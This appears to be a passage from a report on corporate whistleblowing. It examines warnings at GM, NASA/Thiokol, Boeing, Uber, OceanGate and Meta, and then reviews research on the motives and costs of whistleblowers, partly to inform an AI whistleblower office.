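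The regulator did no better. According to Michigan Public, a House committee staff report concluded that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had ample information to discover the defect in 2007. An employee who went to the regulator that year would have been reporting the defect to an agency that had already missed it.

Critics thought Valukas too readily believed that the engineers had simply misunderstood. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, called his report a corporate defence and wrote that it left out material showing that GM's highest managers considered stalling a safety defect. In *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2016), the published record of a hearing, Representative Diana DeGette complained that the report did not fully explain why GM had not treated stalling as a safety issue. The bulletin partly supports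 the critics. Staff who avoided the word "stall" because it suggested a recall must have known that other people would think stalling dangerous. They may have disagreed, but ignorance about the airbags cannot explain why they avoided the word.

GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said the inquiry had found no conspiracy and no evidence that any employee traded safety for cost. Fifteen people left the company, and GM set up a programme called Speak Up for Safety, according to DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report*. Such a programme might have helped Oakley, but it would have done little for Taylor, who did not think he had anything to report.

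### Challenger and the accepted damage

GM's engineers misjudged the danger because they did not know how their own car worked. The engineers who worked on the space shuttle's booster rockets, which the contractor Thiokol built, knew a great deal about the part that failed, and some of them objected to launching Challenger. After the shuttle was lost on 28 January 1986, President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to investigate. Its report that June traced the disaster to the rubber O-rings that sealed the rockets' joints.

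Hot gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights, beginning in 1981. The shuttles returned safely each time, and managers at NASA and Thiokol gradually came to accept some damage. In 1985 NASA formally made the joint a constraint on launches, then waived the constraint for flight after flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving one shot is little comfort for the next. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), named the process "normalization of deviance". In her account, people followed their organisation's procedures, but what counted as acceptable under those procedures slowly shifted.

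In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, wrote to the company's vice president for engineering that a failed joint could cost lives. The evening before Challenger's launch, he and his colleagues told NASA by telephone that the seals might not work in the cold, and Thiokol recommended waiting until the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer, their temperature on the coldest earlier flight. NASA's managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center attacked the recommendation, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's executives then talked privately, and one told the head of engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". The company reversed its advice. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

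The engineers had already lost the argument by then, so their silence at the end of the call probably made little difference. The warning failed at the fourth step because managers did not believe it, or did not think it strong enough to stop a launch. It also never reached the most senior launch officials, because Marshall's managers had the power to pass it up but did not. The commission concluded that those officials would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts.

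Schedule pressure made the objection less welcome. NASA had flown nine shuttle missions in 1985 and was aiming for 24 a year by 1990. An objection like this would once have delayed a launch, but the presumption was now in favour of flying. The commission also found that Thiokol's managers had changed their minds to accommodate a major customer.

The engineers' evidence was weaker than it needed to be. Their charts showed only the flights with O-ring damage, and these included a warm one, so cold did not look decisive. The commission added the flights without damage and found that only three of the 20 launches at 66°F or above had shown heat damage to the O-rings, while all four colder launches had. Thiokol and NASA already had these figures, but nobody presented them that evening. A chart of all the flights might have done more than another objection. However, the commission knew which variable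 to look at, and the engineers had only a few hours to prepare.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a single faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure examined about 600,000 pages of records and published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* in September 2020.

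The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, lets some Boeing employees check the company's work on the agency's behalf. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged that the result could be catastrophic. At least four of the employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. This failure came at the third step of the chain, and it was especially serious because reporting to the regulator was part of their job.

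Fear partly explains the silence. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. But the four may also have thought that other parts of the process had dealt with the problem. Another representative did ask in 2015 whether the design was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, which it was, but Boeing kept the design.

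During the MAX's development, Curtis Ewbank, an engineer who worked on cockpit systems, argued for a feature called synthetic airspeed, which calculates speed independently and can help detect bad sensor readings. According to his 2019 internal ethics complaint at Boeing, managers rejected it because of the cost and the possible need for more pilot training. Boeing had a strong reason to avoid such training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator. But Ewbank filed his complaint after the second crash. During development, he had made a design proposal, which his managers could treat as ordinary dissent.

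Ed Pierson warned Boeing before either 737 MAX crash. He was a senior manager at the 737 factory near Seattle, where late parts and long overtime were leading workers to do jobs out of order. In June 2018 he wrote to the head of the 737 programme that "all my internal warning bells are going off" and asked him to pause production. The factory kept running. After the first crash Pierson wrote to Boeing's chief executive and then to its board, but did not get the shutdown he wanted. His warnings failed because the people with the power to act received them but did not accept his judgement of the risk.

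The production pause that Pierson advised might not have prevented the crashes, although his story is often told as if it would have. He was worried about mistakes in assembly, while the committee attributed the crashes mainly to the design of MCAS and to what Boeing had failed to tell the FAA and pilots about it. A pause would have given mechanics time to rest and inspectors time to find bad wiring, but it would not have changed the software. Pierson has argued that production faults could also explain why the sensors failed, but the official investigations did not establish this.

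The FAA could have acted without a whistleblower. After the first crash, its own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency still let the plane fly while Boeing worked on new software, and grounded it only after the second crash, about three months after the estimate.

Boeing strengthened its internal reporting after the crashes, adding new channels. Congress ordered a review, and in February 2024 an expert panel appointed by the FAA reported on Boeing's safety culture after more than 250 interviews. The panel found a gap between what senior managers said about safety and what other employees experienced. Some staff did not know which reporting system to use, and some doubted that the systems would protect them from retaliation. The findings are useful because the panel interviewed ordinary employees as well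 as known whistleblowers, although it was looking for weaknesses in a company already in disgrace.

### Uber's self-driving cars

In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. Five days earlier Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving unit, had told the head of the unit and other executives and lawyers by e-mail that test cars were "routinely in accidents" and that some of the human operators lacked proper training. "We shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles," he wrote. He suggested running far fewer cars and putting two people in each. Amir Efrati published the contents of the e-mail in *The Information* in December 2018.

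The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported on the crash in November 2019. It found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also faulted how Uber assessed risks and supervised operators, which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one in the autumn before the crash. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software was not designed to expect pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk and never classified her correctly.

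Miller could not have known about that flaw from accident counts alone. His remedy might still have worked, because a second person could have watched the road or told the operator to put down her phone. When Uber resumed testing on public roads that December, it put two employees in each car.

Herzberg died five days after Miller's e-mail, when the warning had reached the fourth step. Uber had little time to redesign its test programme but enough to suspend it, so its failure to act is weaker evidence of indifference than GM's years of delay. Uber's longer failure was that, before the e-mail, it had no separate safety division and rarely reviewed recordings of its operators, so its managers had no routine way of learning what Miller told them. Regular reviews of the recordings would have given the company the same information without anyone having to take a personal risk.

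### David Lochridge and OceanGate

OceanGate, a company in Washington state, sold trips to the wreck of the Titanic in Titan, a submersible with a carbon fibre hull. Titan imploded on 18 June 2023, killing all five people aboard, including the chief executive, Stockton Rush. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) lists the firing of senior staff, and the threat of more firings, among eight primary causes of the disaster because these discouraged people from raising concerns.

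In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, submitted an inspection report on the first Titan hull that listed 26 items needing correction or further attention. He wanted no trials of the vessel until the company had dealt with them. Stockton Rush, the chief executive, recorded the two-hour meeting that followed. He told the group that Lochridge's view of the correct way to work was "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take". OceanGate fired Lochridge four days later.

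Under De George's conditions, Lochridge would have gone to the board next. The Coast Guard found that Rush dominated the board and that its members mostly listened to his plans, so this would probably have achieved little. Lochridge instead complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency for workplace safety, that his dismissal broke a law protecting seafarers who report dangers. The agency had a backlog, and its investigator received evidence from both sides but never began work on the case. OceanGate sued Lochridge that June and accused him of giving OSHA confidential information. He withdrew his complaint in December 2018, citing the emotional toll and the lack of progress.

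OSHA could examine how OceanGate had treated Lochridge, but the Coast Guard was responsible for the vessel's safety. The OSHA investigator emailed a Coast Guard officer about the case in February 2018, but a later forensic search found that the message never arrived. Lochridge did not contact the Coast Guard himself. His external report failed at the fifth step because it stayed with an agency that could not inspect the hull. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) lists an ineffective whistleblower process among the factors in the disaster. OSHA now sends such reports to a shared address that Coast Guard staff monitor continuously.

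Lochridge testified that he believed the Titan tragedy might have been prevented "if OSHA had attempted to investigate", according to Manila Bulletin's *A key employee says the Titan sub tragedy could have been prevented*. The Coast Guard found only that early intervention might have led OceanGate to comply with the rules or abandon its plans.

Lochridge, however, had inspected a different hull from the one that imploded. OceanGate retired the first hull after another employee objected. In spring 2019 its director of engineering refused to approve dives to the Titanic because the hull was flexing too much, so Rush scheduled more test dives. A pilot then found a crack in the carbon fibre. The director told the company that nobody could repair the hull safely, and tests confirmed that it could no longer reach the Titanic. OceanGate acted on this warning, which probably saved lives, but it fired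 the director that July and did not tell its customers about the crack.

OceanGate then built another carbon fibre hull and took it no deeper than 170 metres in test dives before carrying customers to a wreck at about 3,800 metres. In July 2022 people aboard heard a loud bang as Titan neared the surface. The NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) found that layers of the hull had probably separated at about that time, and that OceanGate misread the sensor data that should have made it stop diving. A contractor passed on customers' worries about the bang, along with her own about the navigation system. A director told her she had a bad attitude and lacked "an explorer mindset", and OceanGate sent her home before her contract ended.

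By 2023 the company was short of money, and the senior engineering jobs were vacant. People who might have repeated the director's refusal had left. The Republic's *Titan sub disaster tied to ignored warnings and weak oversight* reports that the lead engineer on the earlier vessel had felt pressure to get it ready and had refused to pilot it. His successors were mostly junior staff and contractors, who knew less about the vessel's history and had less standing to challenge Rush.

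Many witnesses gave evidence of fear at OceanGate, and the recording of Rush's meeting with Lochridge supports them. But some of those witnesses had lost their jobs, and Rush was not alive to answer them. The NTSB put less weight on fear. It named inadequate engineering as the probable cause, with weak rules and the flawed analysis of the sensor data as contributing factors. The two accounts are compatible, since a company that drives out its critics tends to do worse engineering, but they suggest different remedies. Better protection for staff would help only if somebody still working there understood the data.

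### Would more whistleblowing have prevented the harm?

More reports would have helped most at Boeing. The employees who knew about the simulator test had specific information that the FAA lacked, and the agency had the power to demand a different design before any passengers flew. The benefit is still uncertain, given how the FAA responded to the first crash. But delaying certification is easier than grounding a fleet, so the same information would probably have had more effect in 2012 than in 2018.

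At GM, the most important report could only have come from DeGiorgio, who knew he had changed the switch. He would have been exposing his own conduct, and protection from retaliation gives someone in that position little reason to come forward. Other employees could have complained more loudly about stalling, but unless one of them had connected the stalling to the airbags, the complaint would have gone back to committees that already knew about the stalls and considered them a nuisance.

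In the remaining cases employees spoke before the disaster, and several had senior jobs. Boisjoly's objection reached NASA, Miller's e-mail reached the head of his unit, and Lochridge's report reached his chief executive and a federal agency. Encouraging more people to speak might still have helped by showing that the worry was widespread, though OceanGate's experience gives some reason for doubt. More than 20 submersible professionals signed a letter in 2018 urging Rush to follow the industry's safety practices, and he carried on after receiving a copy. The employees more obviously needed someone to report to who was independent of the launch, the test programme or the company, and who had the authority to stop it.

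These judgements all benefit from hindsight. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how predictable it was. Inquiries can make the same error because they search the files for warnings about the failure that occurred. NASA, Boeing and GM received many other warnings, and their managers could not have stopped work for every one and still flown shuttles or sold cars. Nobody has counted how many of those warnings proved groundless.

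One way to allow for this is to ask how much it would have cost to check the warning at the time. Boisjoly's colleagues wanted to wait for warmer weather. Lochridge wanted more tests of a hull before people dived in it, and Miller wanted a second person in each car. GM could have taken apart two ignition switches, as the family's expert eventually did. A manager could have agreed to any of these steps knowing only that the warning might be right. Pierson's request is harder to judge this way, because stopping the 737 line would have cost Boeing a great deal and he could not point to a specific defect that the pause would fix.

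## Leaked documents: social media and other online platforms

GM could have taken its ignition switch apart to look for a defect, but no similar inspection can show whether a social media app harms teenagers' mental health. Teenagers become depressed for many reasons, so the harm an app does may show up only as a difference in averages across millions of users, with no identifiable victims. The companies hold the best data on such differences. Much of what they do is also lawful, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields American platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Insiders at Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, had no failed part or approved dose to cite, so their main evidence was the company's own research.

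### What Frances Haugen copied

Frances Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 as a product manager and worked on political misinformation, then on counter-espionage. She told the Senate in *Statement of Frances Haugen* (Haugen, 2021) that she took the job because someone close to her had become radicalised online. Facebook broke up her first team after the 2020 election, and she began talking to Jeff Horwitz, a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal*. Before leaving in May 2021, she used her phone to photograph documents on her computer screen. They included research reports, presentations and staff discussions from the company's internal network, much of which any employee could open. CNN's *Facebook whistleblower testifies company 'is operating in the shadows'* puts the total at tens of thousands of pages.

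Facebook's own researchers did the Instagram studies that made the documents famous, and they had already presented the results inside the company. Haugen took her colleagues' internal reports to outsiders who might act on them. Facebook replied that she had worked there for less than two years and had never attended a decision-making meeting with its top executives. But people could read the research slides themselves and did not have to rely on her account of them.

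The *Journal* began publishing its articles in September 2021, and Haugen testified to the Senate on 5 October. Her lawyers at Whistleblower Aid, a non-profit, had also filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *Facebook Whistleblower Files Disclosures with SEC* (Hendrix, 2021) reports that the complaints alleged "material misrepresentations and omissions" in what the company told investors about teenagers' mental health, political division and human trafficking.

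The SEC could demand records from Facebook, and federal law protects people who report to the agency, but it investigates in private and has no power to make an app safer. The newspaper could reach parents and legislators but could not protect Haugen from a lawsuit. She wanted Congress to act, particularly by giving outside researchers access to the company's data, because "almost no one outside of Facebook knows what happens inside Facebook".

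### What the Instagram research showed

The *Journal* said in the headline of its best-known article that Facebook knew Instagram was toxic for teenage girls. The article quoted a 2019 slide: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Raychoudhury, Facebook's head of research, replied in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021) that the figure covered only girls who said they had body image issues. Of those girls, 22% said Instagram made them feel better and 45.5% said it made no difference, which leaves about a third who felt worse. For the other 11 problems on the slide, including loneliness and anxiety, girls who had the problem were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it hurt.

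The correction matters, because a third of girls with body image issues is fewer than a third of all girls. But the misleading wording was Facebook's own, and the *Journal* sentence that Raychoudhury quotes does say the slide summarised research on girls "who experience the issues". Good results on the other 11 problems also don't cancel out the bad one on body image. Among girls who had felt sad, 57% said Instagram made things better and 9% said worse, but the app could still harm a large number of those who dislike their bodies.

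Facebook's criticism of the method was stronger. The finding that teenagers blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression came from focus groups of 40 teenagers, chosen because they were already struggling. Before releasing one set of slides, Facebook added notes in which it correctly wrote that the research could not support claims about cause. A girl who dislikes her body may feel worse on Instagram because she sees more bodies there, or she may blame the app for a feeling she would have had anyway.

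The choice of denominator also changed how alarming the results sounded. The *Journal* reported that among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 13% in Britain and 6% in the United States traced them to Instagram. Facebook answered that this was about 1% of everyone in the survey. The survey covered 2,605 teenagers, so 1% is roughly 26 people. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither shows how many of those teenagers would have been suicidal without Instagram.

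Experiments could get closer to an answer, and Facebook had run some. In Project Daisy, it hid the number of "likes" on posts. *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a study of the leaked documents, says that the project was meant to reduce teenagers' stress and that the documents suggested it was also meant to improve the company's reputation. The *Journal* reported that hiding likes did not change overall measures of well-being. A second experiment, Project Mercury, became public only in November 2025, when Reuters described court filings about it. In 2020, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and said that its method was flawed. The participants knew they had given up Facebook, which could have influenced their answers.

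The documents that Haugen copied therefore support a narrower charge than the *Journal*'s headline. They are stronger evidence that Facebook gave a one-sided account than that Instagram made anyone ill. The company's researchers had found signs of serious harm to some teenagers, while its executives stressed the benefits in public. In March 2021, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told Congress that using social apps to connect with people could be good for mental health.

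### Safety concerns as securities complaints

A complaint to the SEC relies on that difference. No American agency approves social media apps before release, but the SEC polices what companies tell their investors. The whistleblower argues that the company called its product safe when its own research suggested otherwise, and that investors would care because an unsafe product can drive away users and advertisers or bring lawsuits. If so, the company has misled investors about something important to them, which is illegal even if the product is legal.

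Facebook had already paid the SEC $100 million in 2019 for telling investors that someone might misuse its users' data when it knew that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had done so. The SEC also bars companies from using contracts to stop people from reporting to it, which is partly why insiders complained to the agency in 2024 about OpenAI's contracts.

Two heads of security used the same law. Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker, ran security at Twitter until the company fired him in January 2022. That July he complained to the SEC, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. He alleged that about half of Twitter's staff could get into its live systems and that executives had misled the board and regulators about security. Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, which Meta owns, sued Meta in September 2025. He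 alleges that about 1,500 engineers could reach users' personal data without proper monitoring, and that the company retaliated when he objected. Each company said it had dismissed its accuser for poor performance and that his claims were distorted.

Unlike Haugen, Zatko and Baig could each cite an FTC order that required his company to protect users' data. This put them in a position closer to that of the drug company insiders. Even so, Zatko's complaint had little visible effect on Twitter's security. Elon Musk cited it when he tried to get out of his agreement to buy the company, then bought it anyway in October 2022 and dismissed about half the staff. These changes made it hard to separate the complaint's effects from those of the takeover.

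The main weakness of relying on securities law is that a company commits no fraud if it tells investors about a danger. Facebook could have told them that Instagram worsened some girls' body image and continued selling advertisements on the same app. Vague promises are also hard to challenge, because courts often hold that no reasonable investor relies on a statement such as "safety is our priority". A danger may also be serious for a few thousand people but too small to matter to the finances of a company with $201 billion in annual revenue.

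Any money also tends to go to the wrong people. Ohio's public pension fund sued Facebook in November 2021, saying that the disclosures had cut the company's market value by more than $100 billion. If the fund wins, the compensation will go to shareholders rather than teenagers. The SEC has not announced a penalty arising from Haugen's complaints.

Employees may also lose the protection of these laws if they talk to reporters. Baig sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees who report fraud against shareholders to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court held that the act did not protect two Boeing auditors who had given information to a newspaper. The law protected Haugen's complaints to the SEC, but her documents had their greatest effect through the *Journal*'s reporting.

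### Zhang, Béjar and Wynn-Williams

Sophie Zhang tried to change Facebook from inside before Haugen left. She was a junior data scientist whose job was to find fake likes and comments. In her spare time she found that people running the Facebook page of Honduras's president were using hundreds of fake pages to make him look popular, and that Azerbaijan's ruling party was harassing opponents in a similar way. Facebook took almost a year to remove the Honduran network after she reported it. Her managers had the evidence and the power to act but put other work first.

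Facebook fired Zhang in September 2020, citing poor performance, and she has acknowledged neglecting her assigned work to pursue the political cases. She turned down about $64,000 in severance because it came with a non-disparagement agreement. BuzzFeed News published parts of her farewell memo that month, and she told her story in *The Guardian* in April 2021. Her evidence was in some ways firmer than Haugen's, since an investigator can count fake pages and trace who runs them. But it led to much less action in the United States, probably because the victims were abroad and no American regulator was responsible for them.

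Arturo Béjar was a director of engineering at Facebook from 2009 to 2015 and returned as a consultant in 2019, after strangers sent his teenage daughter sexual messages on Instagram. His team surveyed users about their experiences over the previous week, and about one in eight of those aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances. Meta's public reports were far more reassuring because they measured how often people saw posts that broke its rules. Many unwelcome messages break no rule, and many users never report them.

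On the day Haugen testified, Béjar e-mailed these findings to Zuckerberg and other executives. He said Zuckerberg never replied. In 2023 he went to the *Journal* and the Senate, and in August 2026 he was a leading witness for four states in their trial against Meta. *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach* (Ortutay, 2026) reports his testimony that this was the company's attitude to users under 13. Meta rejected the states' claims and said the evidence would show its commitment to safety. Béjar could explain to a jury how the company had collected the numbers and who had received them, which the documents alone could not do.

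Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, had signed the kind of agreement that Zhang refused. Facebook fired her in 2017. Her memoir, *Careless People* (2025), accuses executives of sexual harassment and of helping China's government censor users in the hope of entering the Chinese market. Meta called the book a mixture of old claims and false accusations. The day after its US release, a private arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting it and disparaging the company. He found that Meta would probably win its claim that she had broken her severance agreement, but he did not decide whether the book was true.

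The order did not bind the publisher, and the book became a bestseller. Wynn-Williams had also complained to the SEC in 2024, and she testified to a Senate subcommittee a month after the order. So the agreement did not keep her allegations secret, but it stopped her from answering Meta's criticism in interviews. Other former employees who had accepted severance pay could also see from her case what consequences they might face for speaking.

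### What happened to research inside Meta

In October 2021 Zuckerberg wrote that attacking companies for studying their own effects would teach them that it was safer not to. He promised that Facebook would continue its research. The *New York Times* reported the same month that the company was restricting some internal discussion groups about safety to staff who worked on the subject. Haugen had gathered much of her material from such groups.

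Four years later, six current and former employees gave Congress documents about research in Meta's virtual-reality division. Two of the six testified in September 2025. Sattizahn (2025), in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, said that after Haugen's disclosures, lawyers had to approve researchers' plans, data and reports, and that the company softened or erased findings. Savage (2025), in *Statement of Cayce Savage*, said that her assigned lawyer forbade her to study the kinds of harm children encountered in virtual reality. She read public reviews of the apps instead. In a letter published by Senator Blackburn's office (2025), ten senators described a "Social Issues Protocol" that required additional review of research on topics such as suicide, eating disorders and bullying.

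Even so, 44% of virtual-reality users in one of Sattizahn's surveys reported harm in the previous three weeks. The figure covers experiences as different as rudeness, reported by 39% of users, and physical sexual advances from another person's avatar, reported by 14%. Sattizahn said that Meta then removed questions about psychological harm from his research because it considered the answers too risky to know.

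The sharpest dispute is over an interview with a family in Germany. The researchers say they heard about adults propositioning a child for sex in virtual reality, and that Meta told them to erase the evidence. Meta neither confirmed nor denied this, but said that privacy law requires companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. In *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (2025), her written answers to senators, Savage says the information came from the child's mother and older brother, and that the mother had consented. If the company deleted the record, outsiders have little evidence beyond the researchers' accounts.

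Meta denies suppressing research. It said that lawyers never edited results, that the new rules were meant to make research accurate, and that it had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. Savage answered that approved studies did not always take place. Project Horton, her proposal to study how to check users' ages, won approval but never went ahead. In October 2025, a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that Meta could not use lawyer-client confidentiality to withhold messages in which its lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings about teenagers.

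There is therefore good evidence that Meta tightened control and restricted access, but weaker evidence that it did less research. Savage and Sattizahn both joined the virtual-reality division in early 2022, so they could not compare it with the years before the leak, and Meta has not published a count of its studies from that time. Meta also had a reason for caution besides Haugen's leak, because families and states were starting to sue, and a court can order a company to hand over its research whether or not anyone has leaked it. Still, Savage says her managers told her the changes would protect researchers if someone leaked their work.

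At the 2026 trial, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said it was "news to me" that employees had limited how much data on teenagers' safety he saw (Bell, *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*, 2026). A company that restricts research to prevent leaks may leave the next whistleblower with no study to copy, and it may also keep managers and others who could fix the product from learning of the danger.

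### Laws, trials and product changes

The quickest results were publicity and hearings. In October 2021, a group of 17 American news organisations published their own articles based on Haugen's documents, and legislators in Washington, London and Brussels questioned her that autumn. Facebook had already paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13 about two weeks after the *Journal*'s first articles. Attorneys general from more than 40 states and territories had asked it to drop the plan that May, so the leak added to existing pressure.

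Congress did much less with what it heard. The Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required platforms to reduce certain harms to minors, passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, credits Haugen with influencing the European Union's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. She may have helped supporters strengthen or hasten these laws, but both were under way before she went public. The European Commission proposed the first in December 2020, and the British government published a draft of the second in May 2021. The European act lets approved researchers demand data from the largest platforms, which is close to what she asked for.

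The lawsuits did more to change the product. State attorneys general began a joint investigation in 2021, and *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) traces it to the newspaper reports. In 2023, 29 states sued over the app's design and the company's statements, which avoided much of the difficulty with Section 230. Fortune's *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay and filters that alter people's appearance among the features they challenged.

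By the time of the trial, the states no longer depended on what Haugen had photographed. EPIC, a privacy group, says the states' claims relied heavily on research and messages obtained through discovery, the process in which each side must give the other relevant documents. The leak probably helped most by showing the states that such research existed and what to ask for. In *Beyond the Headlines* (2026), Meta complains that the plaintiffs' lawyers quoted its internal documents selectively. It had made the same objection to the *Journal*, but in court it could show a jury the rest of the documents.

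In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million after finding that it had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about sexual exploitation. A judge added $567 million in August, according to the Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). Meta said it would appeal, and it has also appealed a Los Angeles verdict that blamed it for a young user's addiction. New Mexico had its own evidence, gathered by investigators who posed as children online.

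Meta settled with the states on 26 August 2026, just over a week into their trial, without admitting wrongdoing. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that the judge approved the agreement the same day. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that about $12 billion of the headline $17 billion is guaranteed. The rest depends on whether competitors accept similar terms. Spread over ten years, the guaranteed part costs Meta about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of its 2025 revenue.

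The changes to the apps may matter more than the money. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., both of which only a parent can lift. Meta must also hide like counts from teenagers and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. It had tested hiding likes seven years earlier, and the results gave little reason to expect a large effect on well-being. The time limits are more promising because they are on by default. Parents had to turn on Instagram's supervision tools themselves, and only 2% had done so in one survey cited in the senators' letter. But the limits won't work for teenagers who pass as adults, and Meta's own research found that more than half of teenagers using its headsets lied about their age.

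These changes came five years after Haugen's disclosures, compared with one to three years in the drug and blood-testing cases where regulators could act directly. Meta had introduced other protections in the meantime, including special accounts for teenagers, which the campaign group Fairplay judged ineffective in its report *Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025). The settlement gives an independent auditor access to Meta's staff, internal documents and raw data. Béjar told Bansal and Hendrix that someone outside the company must also measure the harm young people experience. Even if the auditor measures this harm, parents will probably not see the results, because the states must keep the auditor's reports confidential.

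## Interviews and collections of cases: motives, routes and personal costs

Haugen, Lochridge and Franklin are well known because their warnings became public, so their experiences may not be typical. Researchers have looked for wider patterns by interviewing groups of whistleblowers, coding published accounts of famous cases, and tracking people who called an advice line. Each method reaches different people, which explains many of the differences in their results.

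### Twenty-six whistleblowers from the drug industry

Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers’ Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, looked for whistleblowers in 17 federal qui tam cases that drug companies had settled between January 2001 and March 2009, including the Neurontin case. Justice Department officials helped them choose the cases. They identified 42 whistleblowers through court papers and lawyers, and interviewed 26 of them, typically for about 40 minutes. Twenty-two of those interviewed had worked for the company they sued, and the other four had come across the fraud from outside.

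Sixteen of the 22 insiders discovered the fraud after changing jobs, ten by joining a new company and six through a promotion. Newcomers may notice practices that their colleagues have come to accept, as NASA's managers came to accept damaged O-rings. But people in the drug industry may change jobs often, and the researchers did not interview employees who stayed silent, so we can't tell whether newcomers are more likely to report.

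Eighteen of the insiders first tried to fix the problem internally. One went to the head of the department, then to an executive vice president, and then to the chief executive. Companies told four insiders that the conduct was legal and told 12 to follow orders. Only six of the 26 whistleblowers set out to bring a qui tam suit. The rest decided to bring one after consulting a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or after family or friends encouraged them.

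The suits took 4.9 years on average, and 14 of the insiders actively helped the investigators, in some cases by secretly recording their colleagues. Eighteen insiders said their companies had pressured them with exclusion, bribes, threats or dismissal. For at least eight, the financial consequences were devastating. One sold two houses and lost all his or her retirement savings. Thirteen people reported stress-related health problems, such as panic attacks, insomnia and shingles, and six reported divorces or other serious family conflict. None of the four outsiders described similar troubles. This suggests that the harm came more from the insiders' position at work than from the lawsuits, although four people is a very small comparison group.

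All 26 whistleblowers received money. After legal fees and taxes, the amounts ranged from $100,000 to $42 million, with a median of $3 million. Most still thought this was small for the time they had spent and the damage to their careers. Only two of the 22 insiders still worked in the drug industry. Even so, 22 of the 26 felt that their actions were important. These were successful cases, in which the government had joined the suit and the company had paid, so whistleblowers whose suits failed probably had a worse time.

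### Thirty well-known cases

Beri and Baker covered a wider range of industries because they wanted evidence for designing an AI whistleblower office. They drew 30 cases at random from lists compiled by the Government Accountability Project and Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and include Franklin's and Lochridge's. They read published interviews, news reports and academic work rather than interviewing anyone, usually spending between 90 minutes and three hours on each case. They recorded details such as the whistleblower's age, apparent motives and who first received the disclosure.

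Published accounts often leave such details out, so many of the results are ranges. For example, Beri and Baker found that 17 of the 30 whistleblowers had suffered retaliation and could not tell in three other cases, so the rate for the group is between 57% and 67%. This range allows only for missing information about these 30 people. Even if they had been a random sample of all whistleblowers, 17 out of 30 would be consistent with a true rate from about 39% to 73%.

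At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, usually alongside others. At least a third also bore a grudge, and 27% had a financial motive. The most common forms of retaliation were harassment and dismissal, but four people received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%. Half of the first reports were external, compared with at least 83% of the last ones.

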